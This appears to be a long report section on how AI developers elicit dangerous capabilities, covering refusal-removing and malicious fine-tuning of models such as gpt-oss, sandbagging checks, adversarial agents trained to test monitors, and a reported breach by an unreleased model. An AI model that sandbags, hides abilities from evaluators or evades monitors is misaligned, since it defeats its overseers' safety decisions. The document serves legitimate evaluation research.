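The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has an appendix on elicitation, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. Companies that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods should match the capabilities of potential misusers and suit the way the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and more computing time.

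The Code therefore doesn't explicitly require fine-tuning, but its duty to match what potential misusers could do could require it in practice. Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. A company that publishes its model's weights but tests the model only by prompting hasn't matched what a misuser with a few hundred dollars could do. For a model behind a company's own interface, the duty depends on who could gain access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

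METR (2025) has also published a template framework for companies to adapt to the Code. It requires appropriate safety margins, and state-of-the-art elicitation so that tests don't underestimate a model's capabilities. It distinguishes lighter tests from full evaluations and defines the points during development and deployment that trigger each. A company could therefore reserve expensive fine-tuning for the full evaluations.

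### Who could fine-tune the model

The frameworks consider fine-tuning mainly because some attackers could do it. Published weights are the clearest case, so OpenAI has good reason to single them out, and it applied the idea to its gpt-oss models.

Fine-tuning services give outsiders a similar power, although the provider can inspect the data and interrupt the training. OpenAI counts enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as changes that may make an existing assessment of a model outdated. It also lists fine-tuning access among the things it could restrict to trusted customers. This caution is reasonable, since Zhan and colleagues removed most of GPT-4's refusals through the company's own service. The framework's only example of when to fine-tune a model for testing is the release of its weights, but the principle that tests should match the access users are expected to have should also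 cover fine-tuning services.

The access users have to a model also affects which safeguards a company can rely on. OpenAI lists unlearning and training-data filtering together as ways to erase dangerous knowledge. Experiments by Łucki, O'Brien and their colleagues suggest that filtering withstands fine-tuning far better than unlearning does, though the two may look equally good when users can only prompt the model. Unlearning would therefore be a poor reason to consider a model safe for customers to fine-tune.

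Google DeepMind says that releasing a model's weights, or modifying them without authorisation, may allow someone to remove any safeguard. It therefore recommends a level of security against theft for each dangerous ability, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protections against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. It reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help have low or medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft.

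This reasoning is sensible for the danger it addresses, but it doesn't cover everyone who might steal a model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, yet it recommends the same security level because defenders could adapt and stronger security would slow innovation. A state that stole such a model could fine-tune it with good data and far more computing power than an ordinary criminal has, so a test that only removes refusals would probably underestimate what that state could do.

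OpenAI also has a rule for models it fine-tunes itself. If it judged the original model to be below its High level of danger, the fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This presumption is safer if tests of the original model brought out most of its abilities, because OpenAI's later training could bring out a latent ability that the tests missed.

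### Models that hold back

OpenAI calls for an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging when a model might be doing it, or a conservative upper bound on how well the model would perform without sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the EU Code likewise lists minimising deception by the model as one purpose of elicitation.

In Taylor and colleagues' contest, training a model on a demonstration of the task recovered hidden skills that training it to comply did not. So a helpful-only model doesn't solve the problem of sandbagging, and a company concerned about sandbagging has a reason to fine-tune on the tested task even if outsiders will never have the weights.

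Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from its dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Sonnet 4.5 looked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, and for signs that the model had considered any of these. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes this account from the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a release.

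A sample of that size can find fairly rare behaviour if the grader recognises it. If the model openly sandbagged in 0.3% of transcripts, the chance of at least one appearing in the sample would be

$$1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 95\%$$

A deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to give wrong answers deliberately without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. He doubts that this will remain true when it matters most. Fine-tuning can help because it doesn't depend on what the model reveals about its intentions.

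OpenAI also has a different use for harmful fine-tuning, which is to test the systems that monitor its models. Its testers may train an "arbitrarily adversarial agent" and see whether the monitors catch it. This training needs to make the agent misbehave convincingly, but it doesn't need to show whether the original model had the agent's skills.

### Allowing for what the tests missed

OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. It says it accounts for this uncertainty and retests when necessary, but doesn't specify how many points to add to a score.

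This allowance matters because of the order of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI first runs an automated test, having chosen in advance a result that would indicate the model may have reached a dangerous level. If the model falls short of that result, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. The group can also order a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. If the automated test underestimates the model, the inquiry may end before anyone has tried harder to bring out the model's abilities.

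Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which should flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The resulting buffer mainly allows for progress between assessments, so it covers weak elicitation only if the company makes it larger.

Suppose that the dangerous level corresponds to a score of 70% on some test, that further development adds 4 points a month, and that the next assessment is three months away. The alert threshold should then be

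$$70 - (3 \times 4) = 58\%$$

If the testers miss 10 points that fine-tuning would have brought out, a model that scores 57% sets off no alert, although it could reach 67% and will be at the dangerous level in about three weeks. To allow for both problems, the company would need to set the alert at 48%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a company must estimate how much its elicitation misses before choosing a margin.

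Companies could estimate how far prompting understates a model's capabilities by fine-tuning some models and comparing the results with those from prompting. The estimate might not apply to a model that hides its capabilities, since the gap would then be much larger than usual, but it would at least cover ordinary failures of elicitation.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it does in its own tests, and concludes that the tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into eliciting that ability than it does. For that ability, it may look at how much its models have sped up its own research. This evidence is more convincing than a short test, since thousands of hours of real use are likely to reveal more of what a model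 can do.

A model's abilities can also change after pretraining. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under version 3.1, the company instead checks various versions of a model for material changes after a post-training run. Both policies address the problem that a test of the base model alone would soon be out of date. The fine-tuning they cover is the company's own product development, not a simulated attack.

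OpenAI uses another kind of margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule out that it has. In August 2026 it applied this rule to Astra, a forthcoming model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* says that internal evaluations and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

The rule is useful because it doesn't require proof of danger before the company acts. But it works only if the evaluators are uncertain when they should be, and a very low score from weak elicitation may make them too confident that the model is safe.

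### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels in each area it tracks. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

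Cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI declared a model Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions for this rating, either of which is enough. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking such targets.

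The halt was partial and temporary. Axios reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and left many Astra and cybersecurity workloads paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as its first model to reach the Critical level and the most capable it has broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026). So under the framework, OpenAI can eventually release a model that reaches Critical if it decides that its safeguards are good enough.

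When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the company decides that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the threshold. This is legitimate when new evidence shows that the old threshold was too cautious. But if the evidence comes from prompting alone, the change may remove the margin meant to protect against weak elicitation.

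The policy also allows the company to publish a model's weights despite a dangerous result if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Fine-tuning would be most informative in that situation, because the company can't take the weights back if someone later brings out an ability its tests missed.

### What system cards report

In February 2026, Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 followed in April and clarified two passages, including the definition of the threshold for AI research. The company's system cards show how some of its tests work in practice.

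The system card for Claude Opus 5 assesses ability separately from willingness. Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The released model refused, and the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. The test didn't measure how well the model would do after training on successful campaigns.

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its level for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its level for new ones. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

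Fine-tuning on the task would be most useful in a close case like this, where the model is just below a threshold and even a small improvement could determine which safeguards the company needs. If a helpful-only model is far below a threshold, a modest improvement won't change the decision. If it has already crossed the highest threshold, as Astra did in cybersecurity, better elicitation can't put it in a higher category.

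Anthropic also describes different attackers from those in Google DeepMind's argument about theft. Google DeepMind expects most of the additional biological and chemical danger to come from people who lack the means to steal a well-protected model. But well-resourced attackers are the most likely to steal one, and they could then afford to fine-tune it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) introduced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional protections that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Results from Mythos can therefore help estimate what a user could do if Fable's additional protections failed. But removing these protections is different from making a helpful-only model, and neither step trains the model to get better at dangerous tasks.

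For GPT-6 Astra, the *Preparedness Framework* would call for testing a low-refusal version with good tools, but would not expressly call for fine-tuning, since OpenAI wasn't releasing the weights. The Critical result in cybersecurity shows that tests of a closed model can reveal serious danger. Such tests can still miss much of a model's ability, even when they find enough to cross a threshold.

Outsiders often can't tell from a published score how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with STREAM, a standard for describing such tests. It found that all the reports needed to list their elicitation conditions in more detail, among other improvements. Without those details, readers can't determine whether a low score came from the released model, a helpful-only version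 or one trained on the task. If a report doesn't mention fine-tuning, readers don't know whether the company tried it.

### Is a helpful-only model enough?

The strongest argument for stopping at a helpful-only model is that most users of a closed model can't fine-tune it. A company wants to know what harm those users could do, and a test that assumed they could fine-tune the model would exaggerate the danger. This fits OpenAI's principle of matching tests to the expected access. The argument is weaker when the company sells fine-tuning or when a state could steal the weights.

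Companies also can't conclude from Dombrowski and colleagues' results that practice on a dangerous task would add nothing. Training on harmful examples barely changed their models' accuracy on dangerous subjects, but those examples didn't demonstrate the tested tasks. In Taylor and colleagues' study, training on one good solution improved some of the ordinary models.

Developers can tolerate this uncertainty when a model is far enough from the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model was far enough from the next level of danger. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about that period, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged significant under-elicitation but argued that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation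 was unlikely to have taken them across.

This defence was fair when models were far from the thresholds. It is much weaker for a model such as Mythos 5, about which Anthropic was unsure. A company that relies on a model's distance from a threshold also needs some idea of how much capability fine-tuning could add, or it can't know whether that distance is enough.

A serious attempt to make every model as dangerous as possible would also take computing power, good data and experts' time, and OpenAI says that frequent releases require tests that can keep up. Some fine-tuning needs few of these resources, however, and a company could easily add training on a single demonstration to an automated test. Good demonstrations of a dangerous laboratory procedure would be much harder to obtain.

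Making a more dangerous version of a model is itself risky. Axios reports growing evidence that leading models can plan and conduct attacks, especially when developers lower their safeguards, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. Any version deliberately trained to attack computers would need similar isolation. Isolation makes worst-case tests slower and more expensive, but a company that can't safely contain such a version should also worry about someone else making one from stolen weights.

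A reasonable compromise would be to include inexpensive fine-tuning in the main tests and save more serious attempts for models that come close to a threshold. OpenAI could make these attempts during its deep dives. But a model with a hidden dangerous ability may score too low to qualify for closer examination, so companies would also need to try the more serious fine-tuning on some low-scoring models.

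## Worst-case fine-tuning of released models

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

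Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker won't use that version. OpenAI likewise says in the gpt-oss model card that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

### The imagined attacker

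The study assumes an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on dangerous subjects, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. That is more than 5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent on removing Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusals. The study also assumes the attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which matters because someone who could would gain little from OpenAI's weights.

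To simulate an attacker, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models. Few outsiders are likely to have had methods as good in 2025, so this choice probably made the estimate more cautious. However, money and methods don't make up for missing data, and Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small and patchy. For example, it included many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws.

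The threat model also leaves out people who may retrain the model, or build on a retrained version, without intending harm. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

Wallace and colleagues did no special training for AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI's framework tracks. They thought the model was far from the dangerous level in that area and that a little more training was unlikely to bring it to that level.

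### Removing refusals, then training for skill

The researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, rather than giving it harmful answers to imitate as the 2023 experiments had done. This reduced refusals to nearly 0%. With mild adjustments to the settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

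Rewarding the model for complying gives it almost no information about biology, so this stage probably taught it little about the subject. The result serves as a helpful-only model.

The researchers also trained separate versions for each subject. For biology, the model practised answering questions while searching the web. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the training included protocols in which o3, another OpenAI model, had planted errors. METR had recommended more data of this kind.

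For cybersecurity, the model worked in a command-line terminal on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player finds and exploits a flaw to obtain a hidden string. It could browse the web, but the researchers blocked every site they found with solutions.

### Biology: what the model refused and what it couldn't do

Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After MFT, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

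In ProtocolQA, the model receives a laboratory protocol that contains an error, along with a description of the failed experiment, and must explain how to fix the procedure. The expert baseline of 54% is the 80th-percentile score among experts who took the test. The fine-tuned model scored below this baseline, even after training on planted errors.

The easiest explanation for these results is that the model had been refusing the first task and could not yet do the second. OpenAI's model card supports this explanation of the Gryphon result, reporting that all the helpful-only versions of gpt-oss seemed able to put together information on all five stages, even without the special training in biology. The released model rarely refused ProtocolQA's harmless questions, so refusals can't explain its low score there.

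The ProtocolQA result doesn't prove that the weights lacked the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models also stayed well below their ceiling when the demonstrations of finding mistakes in code were unlike anything the models would write. Because the errors were planted, the researchers knew the right answers, but the errors included only mistakes that o3 came up with. Better training data might have brought out or taught more. The study does show that one serious attempt with a strong training system wasn't enough.

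Gryphon Free Response is also limited because another language model grades the answers against a detailed marking scheme. This probably favours a model that can write at length on every point, so scoring above a 20% baseline doesn't show that gpt-oss is better at biology than the experts.

The researchers used two more tests of their own. Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of practical know-how that rarely appears in papers. TroubleshootingBench, which is new, contains questions about protocols that experts have used in their own laboratories and that do not appear online. The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3 and with three open models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

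| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | o3 better | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80% | gpt-oss one point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | o3 better | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 experts | o3 better | gpt-oss clearly better |

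The small differences mean little. TroubleshootingBench compares models and experts on 52 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{52}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

On this test even the original gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models, so its lead didn't depend on MFT.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests on dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

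Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. An attacker doesn't care where an answer came from, but a score obtained with browsing may overstate what the weights contain, because the model can find facts online that it never stored.

### Why voting didn't help

Wallace and colleagues also tried giving the model more computing power while it answered, using majority voting, in which several copies of the model answer a question separately and the most common answer is used. This made no difference on Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which they report results for it.

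Voting helps when a model usually answers a question correctly but makes random errors. Suppose a model answers every question in a two-option test correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. A vote among 11 copies would then be right about 75% of the time. But if the model always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the same 40% wrong, voting leaves its score at 60%.

The null result therefore suggests that the model was making consistent mistakes, which is some evidence that the correct answers were missing or out of reach, not just produced unreliably. It doesn't show whether the weights lack the ability or the training failed to bring it out.

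### Cybersecurity: little to uncover

MFT had much less effect on cybersecurity performance. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level challenges held out of training, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3.

The researchers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a sequence of steps. They rated four easy and one medium, and expected a professional could complete them all. Every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

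The original gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity test, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the fine-tuned model make progress in only 4% of its attempts, and in 74% it didn't try to browse. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, using tools badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks with tools, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on hacking puzzles added little.

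They then trained the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and also had it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Unlike the rewards in the main training, the worked solutions could have taught the model techniques it didn't know, so their failure to help much is also evidence against the idea that one cheap dataset would have closed the gap with o3.

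Attackers can also simply try again. To estimate how many attempts they would need, the researchers fitted this curve to the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100 \times \left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt. The exponent $\alpha$ is 1 if the attempts are independent and smaller if the model tends to repeat its failures. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each.

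If $p$ were 20%, to take an invented example, seven independent attempts would be enough to pass 75%. If the model needed 367 attempts instead, $\alpha$ would be about 0.31, and those attempts would be worth only about six independent ones. Wallace and colleagues note that a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but that someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

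### Half the biology data, and no visible deficit

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about dangerous biology during pretraining. It removed hazardous texts with a filter it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

To measure the effect of cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but whose biology data wasn't cut in the same way. They used the same training data to remove o4-mini's refusals and expected it to do better in biology than gpt-oss, but it didn't. They conclude that the cut wasn't an easy way to make gpt-oss safer. More encouragingly, they also suggest that attackers may not gain much from pretraining gpt-oss further on biology.

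The result is weaker evidence about filtering than it may seem, because a fact that appears in 200 documents still appears in about 100 after a random half are removed, and the model may learn it almost as well. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove the whole subject, and their filtered models did resist later training. OpenAI's comparison therefore mainly shows that the biology data contained a lot of repetition.

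According to the model card, gpt-oss-120b answers 16.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while o4-mini answers 23.4%. So gpt-oss seems to store fewer facts in general, yet it did about as well as o4-mini in biology. Perhaps the biology tests depend more on reasoning than on stored facts. Both models could also browse in some of OpenAI's biology tests, so web pages may have supplied facts that gpt-oss lacked.

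Wallace and colleagues' own caveat also weakens the hopeful suggestion about attackers. Doubling the amount of ordinary biology data does not restore the particular documents that the hazard filter removed, and they list restoring those documents among the things that might still have improved their fine-tuned model.

Outsiders disagree about what the filter achieved. A critical post from August 2025, *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, points out that gpt-oss shows no obvious weakness even in virology, where a good filter should have lowered its performance. The post's best guess is that the filter did very little, but it gives a 40% chance that the effect was big. Someone who studies such filtering replied that OpenAI disclosed too little to support any strong conclusion, since it didn't report how much text it removed or how. The filter's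 effect remains unmeasured without a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data for comparison.

### Did OpenAI compare it with the right things?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that in both subjects gpt-oss-120b fell short of High, the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's framework. The case for release also relied on the findings that the fine-tuned model was no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and that on most biology tests at least one other open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss.

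The comparison with other open models was uneven because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own. They lacked the capacity to repeat the training on every other model, and they had no results with comparable tools for most of them. They acknowledge that they underestimate the other models' worst-case capabilities.

They reply that the uneven training favours gpt-oss, so a rival that still scores higher is more capable. By the same reasoning, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss has a small lead, equal training might well erase it. Their reply is good enough for judging how much danger gpt-oss adds to what people can already download, but not for judging how dangerous DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 could become.

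The comparison also depended heavily on timing, since gpt-oss might have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. OpenAI at first planned to compare it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work. OpenAI cites their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

A purely relative standard allows danger to accumulate. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, no single release raises the score much, but together they raise it by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues make this point and say that developers should also consider the absolute level.

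The August 2025 post argues that gpt-oss's absolute level of capability matters more than how it compares with other models. Its writer accepts that the tests strongly suggest gpt-oss is not much better than other open models, but not that they rule out High. The writer puts the probability that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High at about 25%, and the probability for o3 at 35%. If o3 was High, scoring below it is much weaker evidence that gpt-oss is not. The writer also thinks OpenAI made a reasonable but only low-to-moderate effort to bring out the model's abilities, since it did no major research into better methods for biology.

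Even so, the writer tentatively supported the release because of its benefits, including for safety research, though they estimated that it might cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. These are one person's guesses, and others in the discussion disagreed in both directions. One replied that gpt-oss had been trained to do well on benchmarks, did worse on private tests, and posed almost no risk. Another, with laboratory experience, argued that the tests don't measure manual skills, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, and that nobody really knew how much risk such models pose.

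The last objection applies to low scores as well as high ones. If a test measures only some of the skills a weapon requires, a high score doesn't mean that a novice could succeed with the model's help. But a model with a low score might still be useful in ways the test doesn't measure. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless proxies for the steps most likely to hold an attacker back.

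The version of the paper accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations has a slightly different conclusion. The 2025 abstract said that the findings had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the later version, Wallace and colleagues say that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited, a claim that later evidence can test.

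### A study that only OpenAI could run

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study exactly, because it relied on the company's training system and internal data, and OpenAI didn't release the fine-tuned weights. Wallace and colleagues also kept the published description general to avoid helping attackers. Other researchers can still fine-tune gpt-oss in their own way and would refute OpenAI's result if they succeeded, but failing with weaker methods wouldn't confirm it.

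OpenAI partly addressed the problem by asking METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. The reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data, and results from applying the method to o4-mini. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent.

METR contributed 17 of the recommendations and considered six of them urgent. By its own assessment, OpenAI carried out five of the six. For example, it corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were, and reran every model. It also reported results for a version of the model with only its refusals removed, so readers could distinguish refusal from lack of ability.

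METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's response to the sixth recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but didn't say what they were or how it had justified them. This omission matters because o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short on ProtocolQA, but readers can't tell how much OpenAI's decision depended on that result or what score would have changed it.

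METR's recommendations were also limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and its review didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its public statement before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. So the review gives good reason to think OpenAI's method was competent, but it isn't an independent measurement of what gpt-oss can do.

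### What other developers have reported

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (March 2026) looked for similar work by other developers. From the organisations that released language models in 2025, they chose the ten whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the technical report for each one's most popular model.

Of the ten reports, only OpenAI's mentioned testing how the model behaves after tampering. The other nine were from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM, LG, Z.AI and the group behind Llada-8B. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering, though six mentioned removing unsafe data. Reports on popular image and video generators didn't mention tampering tests.

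In a survey that ends in October 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They point out that other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

Researchers also have no agreed procedure for these tests. Casper and colleagues note that results depend on the training data and on settings such as the learning rate, and that trying every combination is impractical. Researchers also disagree on whether to measure an attack by its number of steps, its computing power or the effort involved. Attackers can alter a model in ways other than fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model, removing parts of it, or training a second model to imitate it. OpenAI tested none of these methods in its study.

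### Tests of open models in 2026

The leading open models have improved a great deal since OpenAI's study, and independent groups have tested several of them. The April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5 came closest to harmful fine-tuning. The researchers removed most of the model's refusals for under $500, but they didn't train it to be better at dangerous tasks. They spent less than a two-thousandth of the budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker, so their result is evidence of how cheaply someone can get the model to comply with harmful requests, but much weaker evidence of its maximum capabilities.

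Others have also tested models that people had already altered. A pilot test described by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails on open models whose refusals had been removed by ablation. This result again concerns whether the models will comply with harmful requests.

Government institutes have focused on what models can do, especially in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models, whereas open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks that ranged from work for a technically minded beginner to problems for experts.

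UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' abilities and says it therefore probably underestimated them slightly. OpenAI's results give some support to the view that the underestimate is small, since training on hacking puzzles hardly improved gpt-oss. But gpt-oss failed mainly because it was bad at managing long tasks, and newer models are much better at that. Practicing the techniques a model lacks might help more if it can already sustain a long attack, but a single study of a 2025 model can't settle this.

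UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. They report in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

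Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and with so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Still, this is a marked improvement over the models in OpenAI's study, which could not complete even the easy ranges without hints. The two studies used different ranges, so the results don't measure progress exactly, but they do show that a conclusion about open models in mid-2025 is weak evidence about open models a year later.

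Kimi K3 was clearly weak on a second test, which asks models to turn known flaws in web browser software into working attacks. It didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 attempted the tasks, so the gap is probably one of ability, much like the gap on ProtocolQA. The weights may lack the ability, or the testers' prompts may have failed to elicit it. Fine-tuning on related problems would be the natural way to find out, but the published assessment doesn't describe any.

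Other evaluations of recent open models do not answer this question either. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 on cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. In August 2026, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3 with the official weights running on another company's servers. The comparison tests the effect of filters and reasoning settings, not of training.

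Neither the developers nor any government institute appears to have published a counterpart to OpenAI's study for DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The institutes have the expertise, and they don't need the developer's permission once the weights are public. Timing is a harder problem. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so the institutes were probably testing a hosted model that they couldn't fine-tune. If they wait for the weights, they can still warn defenders about the capabilities that fine-tuning brings out, but nobody can withdraw the model by then.

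## When a fine-tuning result is an upper bound

OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, then drew a conclusion about how dangerous anyone else could make it. That conclusion is harder to justify than the measurement. If a fine-tuned model passes a test, the testers have shown that the original model can be brought at least that far. But if it fails, they know only that their own attempt failed, and they need further premises to conclude anything about other people's attempts.

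Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether a test has brought out everything the model can do. One example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. In the first published test, the model exploited 5% of them. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The weights hadn't changed, so the first result would have been far too low as an upper bound.

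Barnett and Thiergart call this limit fundamental, but they accept that tests could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if the testers were better than attackers at finding its dangerous abilities. This exception makes possible a useful kind of upper bound that covers the people who might realistically try to misuse the model over a stated period.

### From a score to a bound

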